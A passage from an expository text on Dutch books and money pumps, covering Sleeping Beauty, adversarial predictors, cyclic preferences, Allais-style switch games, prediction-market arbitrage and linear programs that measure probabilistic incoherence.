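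Knowing the plan helps her only if she can change what happens in the morning. Rabinowicz points out that she would refuse the three trades if she could decide on them all at once, since any competent adult can see that together they lose money. She loses because she decides on each trade as it comes. People often have to decide this way, since settling everything in advance takes effort and they can't always commit themselves to later choices.

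### Sleeping Beauty

Equal knowledge is harder to define when the first player can lose track of what day it is. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga brought into philosophy in 2000, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. She knows these rules, but when she wakes, she remembers no earlier awakening and can't tell which day it is. The problem is to work out what her credence in heads should be when she wakes.

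"Halfers" say 1/2, because the coin is fair and she would wake up however it landed. "Thirders" say 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, a third of the awakenings would follow heads. Each side has tried to show that the other's answer leads to a sure loss.

*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) describes Christopher Hitchcock's 2004 Dutch book against halfers. On Sunday a bookie sells Beauty a ticket for $15 that pays $30 on tails. At each awakening he sells her a ticket for $10 that pays $20 on heads. Both prices are fair if her credence in heads is always 1/2.

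| Beauty's gain | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday ticket | −$15 | +$15 |
| Awakening tickets | +$10 | −$20 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

Hitchcock also described a book against thirders to show what goes wrong when the bookie knows too much. On Sunday Beauty pays $15 for a ticket worth $30 on heads. On Monday she pays $20 for a ticket worth $30 on tails, which is a fair price for someone whose credence in tails is 2/3. She loses $5 either way. But the bookie has to make the second offer on Monday only. If he also made it on Tuesday, she would buy two of those tickets when the coin landed tails and come out $5 ahead.

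He therefore needs to know what day it is, which Beauty doesn't know. Sending an assistant to stop him from making the offer on Tuesday would not make the game fair because, as Conitzer explains, the whole process that produces the offers must not use information she lacks. If Beauty knew that the offer came only on Mondays, she would learn the day from the offer. Her credence in tails would return to 1/2, and she would turn down the ticket.

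In the Dutch book against halfers, the bookie knows no more than Beauty. Hitchcock has the bookie undergo the same experiment, sleeping and waking when she does and forgetting what she forgets. The bookie makes the same offer every time he wakes, so he never needs to know the day. Beauty could read his whole plan on Sunday and still learn nothing from his offers. The same test is useful in other cases. If the first player knew the second player's plan and an offer would still tell her something new about the world, the second player is using information that she doesn't have.

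### Beauty's choices as evidence

Whether a halfer buys the awakening tickets depends on how she makes decisions. Evidential decision theory recommends the act with the highest expected payoff given that the person performs it. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed the probability of anything the act cannot influence. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* illustrates the difference with an umbrella. Carrying one is evidence of rain, which matters to the probabilities used in evidential decision theory, but it has no effect on whether it rains.

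Suppose Beauty is a halfer who follows evidential decision theory. Buying a ticket today is strong evidence that she also buys one on her other awakening, if there is one, so she expects to gain $10 on heads and lose $20 on tails if she buys. At even odds that is an average loss of $5, so she refuses and Hitchcock's book fails. A halfer who follows causal decision theory treats her choice on the other day as fixed, so she considers today's ticket fair and buys it if offered a tiny bonus.

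Conitzer reports Rachael Briggs's proof that a halfer who follows evidential decision theory and a thirder who follows causal decision theory are both safe from Dutch books of this kind. The proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. Tails leads to two awakenings, so the thirder gives it twice the weight and the halfer counts the bet twice. They therefore accept the same bets. The proof also means that Hitchcock's book doesn't refute the credence of 1/2 by itself, because the strategy that loses money consists of both a credence and a decision theory.

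Zhang (2026), a physicist at Oxford, defends the halfer position partly on this basis in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*. Zhang argues that thirders confuse how much an outcome counts with how probable it is. Someone who wins 1 on heads and 2 on tails gets a third of her winnings from heads in the long run, but nobody would conclude that heads has a probability of 1/3. Zhang blames Hitchcock's book on causal decision theory and recommends that Beauty use evidential decision theory, which lets a halfer refuse the awakening tickets whether she wakes twice or 100 times.

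One of Zhang's objections to causal decision theory is that people normally apply it when the facts that matter are already settled. When Beauty wakes on Monday, her Tuesday choice still lies ahead. But that doesn't seem to matter, because she will have forgotten Monday by Tuesday and so can't influence the later choice. Causal decision theory can therefore hold that choice fixed, just as it would a past event.

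Zhang also says that the loss isn't really sure, because a Beauty who hears about the bets in advance can refuse to join the experiment. But having a safe option like this is part of what makes a strategy incoherent under the definition used here.

Conitzer's own Dutch book, which Zhang's paper cites but doesn't answer, is a greater difficulty for Zhang's position. Conitzer changes the experiment so that Beauty always wakes on both days and sees a coloured room each time. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin, marked "grey" on one side and "opposite" on the other, determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's, which means black after white or white after black.

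Before the experiment, the bookie sells her a $20 ticket that pays $42 if the second coin lands on grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he sells her a $24 ticket that pays $33 if that coin landed on opposite. He makes no offer in a grey room.

| Second coin | First ticket | White-room and black-room tickets | Beauty's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | +$22 | −$24 | −$2 |
| Opposite | −$20 | +$18 | −$2 |

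Suppose she wakes in a white room. It could be Monday with a grey room to come, Monday with a black room to come, or Tuesday after a black room. Conitzer argues that halfers and thirders should both give each possibility a credence of 1/3, so her credence in "opposite" is 2/3. A causal decision theorist values the ticket at $22 (two-thirds of $33) and refuses to pay $24 for it.

An evidential decision theorist also considers the black room. The two rooms have the same role in the experiment, so buying in one is strong evidence that she buys in the other. If the second coin landed on opposite, she makes $9 twice, and if it landed on grey, she loses $24 once. Her expected gain is 2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = $4, so she buys and is certain to lose $2 overall.

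Conitzer sees her mistake as a kind of selection bias. Buying in a black room loses money only when Monday is black and Tuesday is grey. When she is in a white room, she has ruled that case out, so she counts the gains from buying in black rooms but not the loss. The bookie needs to see only the colour of the room, which she can see too.

Beauty could escape by insisting that her choice in a white room is no evidence of what she would do in a black one. Conitzer finds this hard to believe. If we saw someone treat a person on her left kindly, it would be strange to draw no conclusion about how she treats people on her right. His argument also needs only one version of the story in which the two choices are linked, such as one where an examination has shown that the colour of a room has no effect on the part of Beauty's brain that makes decisions.

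Conitzer also gives a version without memory loss, in which two psychological twins share a bank account. One twin wakes whenever the original Beauty would have seen white, and the other whenever she would have seen black. A single bookie who visited both would know more than either twin, so Conitzer uses two bookies, one for each twin, who share their own account.

He thinks this is a serious problem for evidential decision theory, but not necessarily for all of it. The book works when a choice is evidence about other choices by the same person or by someone just like her, but it doesn't obviously apply when a choice is evidence about something else, such as a medical condition or another person's prediction.

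### A seller who predicts the buyer

Predictions cause trouble for causal decision theory instead. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person may take a closed box alone or take it together with a clear box containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if a reliable predictor foresaw that she would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because doing so is evidence that it contains $1 million. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the contents are already fixed and the clear box adds $1,000 either way.

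People who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem usually leave with less money than those who take one, but they never lose any of their own. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, wanted a case where a causal decision theorist does lose her own money. In their Adversarial Offer, a seller has two boxes priced at $1 each, and the buyer may take one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that he predicted she would not buy. Both believe his prediction is right with probability 0.75, and she has no way to choose at random that he can't predict.

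| Seller's prediction | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| She buys box 1 | Empty | $3 |
| She buys box 2 | $3 | Empty |
| She buys neither | $3 | $3 |

Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₀ be her credences that he predicted box 1, box 2 and neither, so that *p*₀ + *p*₁ + *p*₂ = 1. Box 1 contains money with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂, and box 2 with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These probabilities sum to 1 + *p*₀, which is at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. The corresponding box has an expected value of at least $1.50 and costs $1. Her choice cannot change what is in it, so under causal decision theory she should buy a box, with an expected profit of at least 50 cents.

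But whichever box she buys, there is a 75 per cent chance that the seller predicted her choice and left that box empty. On average it contains 0.25 × $3 = 75 cents, so she should expect to lose 25 cents. An evidential decision theorist would use this figure and buy nothing. A causal decision theorist will accept the figure only once she has paid her dollar, because she then knows which box she bought.

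The seller's 25 cents is only an expected gain, because one time in four the buyer finds $3 and makes a $2 profit. To make the gain sure, Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier stage. The seller makes his prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday he tells the buyer that he won't offer them if the buyer pays him 20 cents.

On Monday she cannot commit to refusing the boxes. She knows that she will follow causal decision theory on Tuesday and buy one, though she may not know which. She treats that purchase as an event to forecast and expects it to lose her 25 cents. Paying 20 cents to avoid it looks like a good deal, so she pays. The seller gains 20 cents whatever is in the boxes, and she could have kept her money by refusing both days' offers.

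She would pay the 20 cents on Monday even if she followed evidential decision theory that day, as long as she knew she would follow causal decision theory on Tuesday.

### Whether a predictor knows too much

A seller who fills the boxes himself knows what is in them, and the buyer doesn't. Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this by having an outside predictor fill the boxes and hand them to the seller closed. The seller never looks inside, so he and the buyer have the same information about the contents.

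The buyer gets the same offers at the same prices whatever the predictor wrote down, so she learns nothing about the boxes from them. She can know the seller's whole plan from the start and still pay him on Monday. A critic might compare this predictor to the assistant who keeps Beauty's bookie from making offers on Tuesday, but that assistant's knowledge affects which offers Beauty receives.

How the predictor knows what she will do also matters. If he worked it out from her decision rule, he used knowledge of her strategy, which the condition allows. If he saw Tuesday's purchase in advance, he knew more than she did, like the man who telephoned the train driver. Lu asks for a similar explanation in a puzzle where Death predicts which city a traveller will flee to. He argues that such a story is incomplete until someone explains where Death's power comes from, and that the case against causal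 decision theory looks weaker once they do.

The predictor still knows better than the buyer which box she will choose. Telling her his prediction would not make them equal for long, because if she learned that he expected her to buy box 1, she would follow causal decision theory and buy box 2. One can therefore argue that in the one-stage game she loses to someone who has information she could never use. That argument is much weaker against the Monday offer. To see why she pays, she needs to know only that she will buy a box on Tuesday and that it will probably be empty, and she knows both. The two-stage game with an outside predictor therefore seems to meet the information condition.

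### Replies from causal decision theorists

If nobody could predict a causal decision theorist, nobody could exploit her in this way. But Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the seller only has to predict her choice between the two boxes more than half the time, which is better than random guessing, if he adjusts the prize. With an accuracy of 55 per cent, he could put $2.10 in the box instead of $3. Causal decision theory would still recommend buying, and he would make 5.5 cents on average. People find it hard to be that unpredictable even when they try. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors and won 61 per cent more often than it lost.

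If she tossed a coin to choose a box and the seller couldn't predict the toss, she would find $3 at least half the time and make at least 50 cents on average. But causal decision theory never requires her to toss it, because she has a reason to do so only when the two boxes look equally good, and even then she may just pick one. If the seller can see her toss the coin, he can also discourage her by announcing that he will empty both boxes whenever she does.

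Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, objects to ruling out random choice. He examines a related puzzle, Newcomb insurance, in which a person first chooses one box or two and then bets on whether the predictor was right. If she uses causal decision theory to choose a plan for both steps, each choice looks worse once she leans towards it.

Neal imagines her with a button that switches her choice between one box and two. A bell rings when about ten minutes remain, and the choice on the display when time runs out is final. She keeps pressing the button as her opinion swings back and forth, so the result depends on exactly when she last pressed it. An uncomfortable chair or a passing thought about dinner could change it. Her reasoning amounts to choosing at random, though she never decided to do so. Neal concludes that a rule against randomising is in effect a rule against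 using causal decision theory.

He leaves open whether his argument carries over to the Adversarial Offer. If it does, it may protect a person who keeps changing their mind from an ordinary predictor. It helps less if the buyer is a deterministic computer program, one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples. A seller who has the code can run it beforehand and see which box it picks, however often it switches before settling.

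Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, defends the theory in another way, using a similar game by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells. A person may take one of two boxes or an envelope containing $40. If a predictor called the Frustrater expects her to take one box, he puts $100 in the other. If he expects her to take the envelope, he puts $50 in each box. Ordinary causal decision theory always favours taking a box over the envelope. Solomon replies that a causal decision theorist may dislike risk, and he uses a formula of Lara Buchak's that gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. In his example, that weight is the square of the probability. If she has a credence of 1/2 that the Frustrater predicted the envelope and 1/4 for each box, a box is worth $31.25 to her, so she takes the envelope.

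The same formula can keep the buyer in the Adversarial Offer, whom Oesterheld and Conitzer assumed to be risk-neutral, from losing money. If she thinks each box has a 1/2 chance of containing $3, she values a purchase at 1/4 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 and declines. But a seller who predicts more accurately can offer a larger prize and still profit. Suppose he is right nine times in ten and the prize is $5. At least one box still has a 1/2 chance or better of containing the prize, so she values it at 25 cents or more above its price and buys it. The seller gains 50 cents on average.

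She might instead choose a complete plan on Monday and stick to it. Buying nothing on either day is better than paying 20 cents, whatever is in the boxes, so she avoids the sure loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this but point out that planning doesn't help in the one-stage game, where she has no earlier decision at which to plan. They also ask what happens if the Monday offer goes to her spouse, who shares her bank account and her beliefs. It isn't clear whose plan she would then be following.

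Causal decision theorists can also say that a person's point of view may reasonably change between two decisions. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of causal decision theory would pay to commit herself to one box before the predictor examines her, yet take both boxes afterwards, because she can no longer affect their contents. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that no such change happens between Monday and Tuesday. The predictor finished his work on Sunday, so the buyer has no more influence over the boxes when she pays to avoid them on Monday than she would have when buying one on Tuesday.

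They are more sympathetic to a buyer who refuses to settle on a single credence for each box. She might consider several sets of probabilities, including one that makes box 1 probably empty and another that makes box 2 probably empty, and judge each purchase by the set that makes it look worst. Both boxes then look like bad bets, so she buys neither and has no reason to pay on Monday. In Newcomb's problem she would still take both boxes, because doing so gets her an extra $1,000 on every set of probabilities.

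## Gains that do not depend on outside events

The seller who charges 20 cents on Monday never needs to find out what is in his boxes. The woman with the train tickets loses 30 cents on a pair of them whether or not the train is late. What is in the boxes and whether the train is late have no effect on who ends up with the money. Other sure gains involve no outside event, only a few trades or the players' own moves.

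### Bets that cancel out

Suppose a bookmaker will buy or sell tickets on a horse race, each of which pays $1 if it wins. She prices a ticket on Juniper at 30 cents, one on Magpie at 30 cents, and one on "Juniper or Magpie" at 50 cents. The second player sells her the two single tickets for 60 cents and buys the double ticket for 50 cents. He gains 10 cents whichever horse wins, because any payout he owes on a single ticket is covered by the double ticket. Rabinowicz uses bets of this form to show why the probability that one of two incompatible events happens should equal the sum of their probabilities.

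| Winner | He pays on the single tickets | He collects on the double ticket | His gain, with prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniper | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| Magpie | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| Another horse | $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.10 |

His payouts always match his winnings, so his gain is the difference in prices. The two of them could tear up all three tickets before the race, and neither would be better or worse off.

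Whether the tickets cancel out still depends on the rules for settling them. If the organisers abandon the race and every ticket loses, he keeps his 10 cents. If the rules require refunds instead, he returns 60 cents, gets 50 cents back and gains nothing. Under a refund rule, his gain is therefore sure only if the race is certain to take place.

Online prediction markets sell tickets on elections, sport and other events. If a "yes" ticket and a "no" ticket on the same question each pay $1 when correct, anyone who can buy both for less than $1 makes a sure profit. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) describes such opportunities as rare within a single platform, because most platforms use one pricing mechanism for both sides of a question. But Saguillo (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, found mispriced tickets on the platform Polymarket,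 both within single markets and across related ones, and estimates that traders made $40 million from them during the period studied. These traders needed no opinion about who would win an election. However, the prices come from many people, so a mispricing doesn't show that any one trader's strategy was incoherent.

### Trades with no event

A money pump can work without uncertainty. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When she can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar. But she can tell one lump from three, and she prefers three because she has a sweet tooth.

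Let A be a cup with one lump, B a cup with two and C a cup with three. She prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the cycle that made the earlier money pump possible. If she has A and a waiter charges one cent a swap, she will pay to trade A for C, then C for B, then B for A. She then has her original cup and is three cents poorer, while the waiter has the two cups he started with and three cents more. In the notation used earlier, Ω contains only one outcome, and his gain in it is three cents.

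The waiter has to complete the cycle to be sure of this gain. If he stops after one swap, he has a cent and a one-lump coffee in place of a three-lump coffee. He may be better or worse off, depending on what the coffees are worth to him. After three swaps he has the same coffees as before, so their value to him doesn't matter.

Rabinowicz spells out that the fee must also be small enough not to reverse her preferences at any stage. She must prefer C minus one cent to A, B minus two cents to C minus one cent, and A minus three cents to B minus two cents. She might reply that she never pays for swaps. Gustafsson answers that anyone who really prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, so there should be some price she would pay, even if it is less than a cent.

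In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz stresses that the real point of such arguments is that the drinker's preferences lead her to something strictly worse than she could have had, not that she loses money. The waiter could show this without charging her, by letting the coffee cool a little at each swap so that she ends up with a colder version of the cup she started with. But that would harm her without benefiting anyone, and her strategy is incoherent as defined here only if the second player gains what she loses.

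This simple pump also assumes that she judges each swap separately, and a more careful customer may have ways to escape it.

### Games where only the moves count

In rock-paper-scissors, two players choose their moves at the same time. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. Suppose the loser of each round pays the winner $1, and a draw costs nothing.

If the first player always plays rock and the second player knows it, he plays paper and wins $1 every round. He needs no information about anything outside the game. The first player's loss is also avoidable, since she could have chosen her moves at random.

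She would rather win than draw and rather draw than lose, which is a consistent ranking. Playing rock may also be reasonable in a single round. If she thinks her opponent is equally likely to make any of the three moves, then rock, paper and scissors all have an average payoff of zero. Her problem is that she follows a rule an opponent can know, unlike the coffee drinker, whose problem starts with her preferences.

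A rule that varies its moves can be just as easy to exploit as one that repeats the same move. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) gives the example of a player who cycles through rock, paper and scissors in order. She plays each move a third of the time, so her play looks perfectly balanced to an opponent who only counts moves, but one who knows the order can answer with paper, scissors and rock and win every round.

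Now suppose she tosses two coins before each round. If the first lands heads, she plays rock. If it lands tails, she plays paper or scissors depending on the second coin. So she plays rock with probability 0.5 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The second player knows this rule but can't see the coins.

| His move | She plays rock (0.5) | She plays paper (0.25) | She plays scissors (0.25) | His average gain |
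|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | $0 | −$1 | +$1 | $0.00 |
| Paper | +$1 | $0 | −$1 | +$0.25 |
| Scissors | −$1 | +$1 | $0 | −$0.25 |

His best move is paper, which wins him 25 cents a round on average. But every row contains a loss, so he has no sure gain. Her coin tosses bring an outside event into a game that had none, and he has to move without knowing how the coins landed.

Playing more rounds makes his profit more likely but never certain. If he plays paper 100 times, he wins $25 on average and has about a 1 in 500 chance of making no profit. The law of large numbers, which Schwarz explains with repeated coin tosses, implies that her moves will very likely occur in roughly their expected proportions over a long series, but she could still play scissors 100 times in a row.

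Pursuing an expected gain can also lead to ruin. Schwarz imagines an investor who repeatedly puts all her money into start-ups that have a one in five chance of success and pay back tenfold. Each investment doubles her money on average, yet after ten rounds she is almost certainly bankrupt. The paper player would have a similar problem if he staked everything on each round. His average wealth would grow by a quarter each time, but he would lose it all the first time his opponent played scissors, and his chance of lasting ten rounds would be only about 6 per cent.

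If she instead plays each move with probability 1/3, each of his moves wins, loses and draws equally often, so he can't get even an expected gain. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) notes that this even mixture is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that if both players use it, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. But the mixture gives her no expected gain either, even against an opponent who always plays rock.

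Real players may also reveal their next move through a physical sign, such as a hand movement. If an opponent could read a player's signs perfectly, he could beat any mixture, including the even one. She would then have no safe option within the game, so her loss would not be evidence against her choice of strategy. She would do better to work on hiding the signs.

The definition is very strict because it requires a sure gain. If she plays rock 99 times in 100 and scissors otherwise, her opponent earns an average of 98 cents a round by playing paper. He can still lose any given round, so her strategy is poor but not incoherent.

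### Two cents and a switch

An outside event can also affect the size of a gain but not whether there is one. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) gives an example based on a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a 33 in 34 chance of $2,500. They also prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400.

These preferences conflict if people choose by expected value, however they value the prizes. Let *u*(*x*) be how much someone values a prize of $*x*, with *u*(0) = 0. The preference for the certain $2,400 means that

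*u*(2,400) > (33/34) × *u*(2,500).

Multiplying both sides by 0.34 gives

0.34 × *u*(2,400) > 0.33 × *u*(2,500),

so she should also prefer the 34 per cent chance of $2,400. She prefers the other gamble.

Yudkowsky turns this into a game with a switch, whose settings can be labelled "sure" and "risky". At noon someone rolls a hundred-sided die. If it shows more than 34, the game ends without a prize. Otherwise, the payout depends on the position of the switch at 12:05. The "sure" setting pays $2,400, while "risky" pays $2,500 unless a 34-sided die comes up 34, in which case it pays nothing.

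The switch starts at "sure". Before noon, the player compares a 34 per cent chance of $2,400 with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, so she pays a penny to move the switch to "risky". If the die then shows 34 or less, she compares a certain $2,400 with a 33 in 34 chance of $2,500, and pays another penny to move the switch back.

| Hundred-sided die | Her prize minus pennies | If she had left the switch alone | Difference |
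|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 34 | $2,399.98 | $2,400.00 | −$0.02 |
| 35 to 100 | −$0.01 | $0.00 | −$0.01 |

She always loses either one cent or two, depending on the first die, and her average loss is 1.34 cents. The 34-sided die is never rolled, because the switch is always back at "sure" before the roll would happen.

A player who has just won $2,399.98 may not feel exploited, since she is far better off than if she had never played. She has lost money for certain only compared with leaving the switch alone.

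The same is true of the second player's gain. In Yudkowsky's version, one person both collects the pennies and pays the prize, so he loses almost $2,400 in about a third of games. Suppose instead that a sponsor pays the prize and the second player only operates the switch. He then gets one or two cents if the first player uses the switch and nothing if she doesn't, and he cannot lose money.

### Choosing the baseline

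For ordinary bets, the baseline is usually easy to choose. Schervish and colleagues compare a player's result with the status quo, in which she neither buys nor sells. Choosing a baseline takes more care in the switch game because the player already has a chance of winning something before anyone offers her a trade.

She has no sure loss compared with someone who pays the first penny and then leaves the switch at "risky". If the hundred-sided die shows more than 34, they end up with the same amount. If it shows 34 or less, she is $100.01 worse off when the 34-sided die would have shown 33 or less, and $2,399.99 better off when it would have shown 34.

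The baseline also has to be the same strategy in every outcome. Otherwise hindsight could make almost anyone who places a bet look exploited.

A player who foresees paying the second penny might avoid paying the first by leaving the switch alone. *Money-Pump Arguments* includes a different exploit that works even if she knows everything that will happen. With Yudkowsky's prizes, it begins with the switch at "risky", the setting she prefers before noon. She knows that if the die shows 34 or less, she will get a free chance to move the switch to "sure", and that she will take it. Leaving the switch alone would therefore give her a 34 per cent chance of $2,400.

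The second player offers to lock the switch at "risky" for a penny. The first player would rather have a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, even with a penny less, so she pays. But she could have had the same chance for free by leaving the switch unlocked and turning down the later offer. She is exactly a penny worse off than if she had done that, whatever either die shows.

One can object that this baseline is unfair because she knows she wouldn't stick to the plan. Gustafsson considers a similar objection to a money pump against cyclic preferences. He answers that the player's own preferences prevent her from carrying out the better plan, and those preferences are the target of the argument. Her decision to pay may be sensible given what she expects to do later, but the fault is in the combination of that decision and her later choice.

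Another objection is that she may care about more than money. Schwarz points out that someone who passes up a certain prize for a gamble that was very likely to pay, and then gets nothing, may feel frustrated, and that this feeling should count as part of the outcome. Wanting to avoid that frustration might explain why she prefers the certain $2,400 once she has got past the first die. But she gets little for the two pennies in Yudkowsky's game, because she ends up with the same setting and the same prize as if she had never touched the switch. She could say that she enjoyed having it at "risky" for a few minutes, but if every such feeling counted, no sequence of choices could be a mistake. Gustafsson therefore wants to limit how finely people may distinguish outcomes.

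### Checking a suspected sure gain

A case can be tested by calculating what the second player would end up with in each outcome and subtracting what he would have had under the baseline. If there are finitely many outcomes, his gain is sure exactly when every difference is positive, however small. A gain of one cent in every outcome is sure, but a gain of $1,000 in 99 outcomes with a loss of one cent in the hundredth is not.

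Whether a gain depends on outside events can easily change, as trading between two prediction markets shows. Suppose both offer contracts on whether a ceasefire will begin by June. A trader buys "yes" on one for 55 cents and "no" on the other for 40 cents, and pays 2 cents in fees. He has spent 97 cents and expects to collect $1 whatever happens.

*Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* counts this kind of trade as a certain profit only if the two questions mean the same thing. If the first platform requires the fighting to stop, while the second requires only an announcement, the list of outcomes has to include the platforms settling the question differently.

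| First platform | Second platform | He collects | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | $1.00 | +$0.03 |
| No | No | $1.00 | +$0.03 |
| Yes | No | $2.00 | +$1.03 |
| No | Yes | $0.00 | −$0.97 |

If the two sides announce a ceasefire and keep fighting, both his tickets lose.

Even if the questions are identical, whether he gains depends on what he would otherwise have done with the money. The table compares the trade with keeping 97 cents in a drawer. If the markets take a year to settle and a bank would have paid him 4 per cent interest, his 97 cents would have grown to almost $1.01. Compared with that, he loses nearly a cent whether or not there is a ceasefire.

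## Searching for an exploit and measuring its size

Checking a suspected exploit takes only arithmetic, but finding one can be hard. A few minutes of trial and error is enough for two train tickets, but nobody can try every combination of fourteen tickets on overlapping events, so a failed search does not rule out an exploit. For a list of prices, we can use linear programming, a standard method for finding the best mix of quantities within fixed limits. It gives either the second player's best set of bets or a proof that no set of bets wins for certain.

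### Choosing the stakes

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked language models for probabilities about a stock's return on the next trading day. In one case a model gave these answers, where a "small" move is one of less than about one standard deviation, a measure of the stock's usual daily swing:

- a small fall: 0.4000
- a small rise: 0.3833
- a small move in either direction: 0.8167

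A small fall and a small rise can't both happen, so the third number should be the sum of the other two, 0.7833.

Suppose the first player posts these numbers as dollar prices for tickets that pay $1. Let *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ be how many of each ticket the second player buys, with a negative number for tickets he sells. There are three outcomes, and his gain in each is:

| Outcome | Second player's gain |
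|---|---|
| Small fall | 0.6000*b*₁ − 0.3833*b*₂ + 0.1833*b*₃ |
| Small rise | −0.4000*b*₁ + 0.6167*b*₂ + 0.1833*b*₃ |
| Larger move | −0.4000*b*₁ − 0.3833*b*₂ − 0.8167*b*₃ |

He wants the smallest of these three amounts to be as large as possible. Without a limit on the stakes the problem has no answer, since doubling every stake doubles any sure gain. Andrews and Sarkar therefore cap the total number of tickets, bought or sold, at 1. For any list of prices *p*ᵢ, the problem is to choose the stakes *b*ᵢ and a number *v* so that *v* is as large as possible, subject to

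Σ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ) ≥ *v* for every outcome *j*, and Σ |*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1,

where *M*ᵢⱼ is 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The program is linear because the stakes are only ever multiplied by fixed numbers and added up. (The absolute values are no obstacle, since one can count the tickets he buys and the tickets he sells separately.)

In the example, his best option is to buy a third of a ticket on a small fall and a third of a ticket on a small rise, and to sell a third of a ticket that pays out on either. He pays 26.11 cents and receives 27.22 cents. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so he keeps about 1.11 cents, or 0.011 per unit staked.

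### The nearest coherent prices

To show that no other stakes do better, we compare her prices with any coherent list *q*, meaning a list of averages under some set of probabilities for the outcomes.

1. If those probabilities were right, each ticket would be worth *q*ᵢ on average, and the second player's average gain would be Σ *b*ᵢ(*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ).
2. His smallest gain can't be more than his average gain.
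3. Since his stakes total at most 1, his average gain can't be more than the largest single gap between *q*ᵢ and *p*ᵢ.

So every coherent list sets a ceiling on his sure gain, and the nearest list sets the lowest ceiling. Here is that list for the stock:

| Ticket | Her price | Nearest coherent price | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fall | 0.4000 | 0.4111 | 0.0111 |
| Small rise | 0.3833 | 0.3944 | 0.0111 |
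| Either | 0.8167 | 0.8056 | 0.0111 |

The ceiling is 0.0111, and he has already found stakes that reach it.

The two numbers always meet in this way, and the reason is von Neumann's theorem about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Imagine that the second player picks stakes while an opponent picks probabilities for the outcomes, trying to keep his average gain low. If the second player goes first, the opponent puts all the probability on his worst outcome, which is the problem he started with. If the opponent goes first, the second player puts his whole stake on the ticket with the largest gap, so the opponent picks the probabilities that make the largest gap as small as possible. The theorem implies that the order makes no difference. Therefore

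largest sure gain per unit staked = smallest possible value, over all coherent lists *q*, of the largest gap |*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ|.

Mathematicians call the problem on the right the dual of the one on the left. If the answer is zero, her prices are coherent, and solving the dual gives probabilities that produce them. A sceptic can check those probabilities without repeating the search.

For the woman who posted 60 and 70 cents on the train, the program gives 15 cents per ticket. The nearest coherent prices are 45 and 55 cents, which also had a lower forecasting penalty than hers in every outcome.

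### Other limits on the stakes

The 15-cent figure depends on capping the total number of tickets. In *Two Measures of Incoherence* (1998), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proposed dividing the sure loss by an escrow instead, which is the money a player sets aside to cover the most she could lose on a bet. One measure uses the first player's escrow and the other uses the second player's. Their *Measures of incoherence* (2002) has six measures. Each sizes the bets by the first player's escrow, the second player's escrow or the number of tickets, and then takes either the sum or the largest of these sizes.

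Suppose the second player sells the woman one train ticket of each kind and so gains 30 cents for certain. She could lose 60 cents on one ticket and 70 cents on the other, so her escrow is $1.30. He could lose 40 cents on one and 30 cents on the other, so his escrow is 70 cents. These trades are his best under all four limits below.

| Limit | Largest sure gain |
|---|---|
| One ticket in total | $0.15 |
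| One ticket of each kind | $0.30 |
| $1 of her escrow | $0.23 |
| $1 of his escrow | $0.43 |

Schervish and colleagues add up the escrows even though she can't lose both bets. They deliberately size the bets one at a time, because anyone who offsets the possible losses against each other has already begun to measure the incoherence.

Each limit corresponds to a different way of measuring the distance to coherent prices, as De Bona and Finger (2014) show in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*. With a limit of one ticket in total, the distance is the largest change to any price. With a limit of one ticket of each kind, it is the sum of the changes, which must come to 30 cents for the train. With a limit on her escrow, it is the percentage by which her prices must fall, and cutting both by 23 per cent makes them add up to $1. With a limit on his escrow, it is also a percentage,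 but of the prices she implies for the opposite tickets. By paying 60 cents for "late", she is in effect selling "not late" at 40 cents, and by paying 70 cents for "not late", she is in effect selling "late" at 30 cents. Both implied prices would have to rise by 43 per cent to add up to $1.

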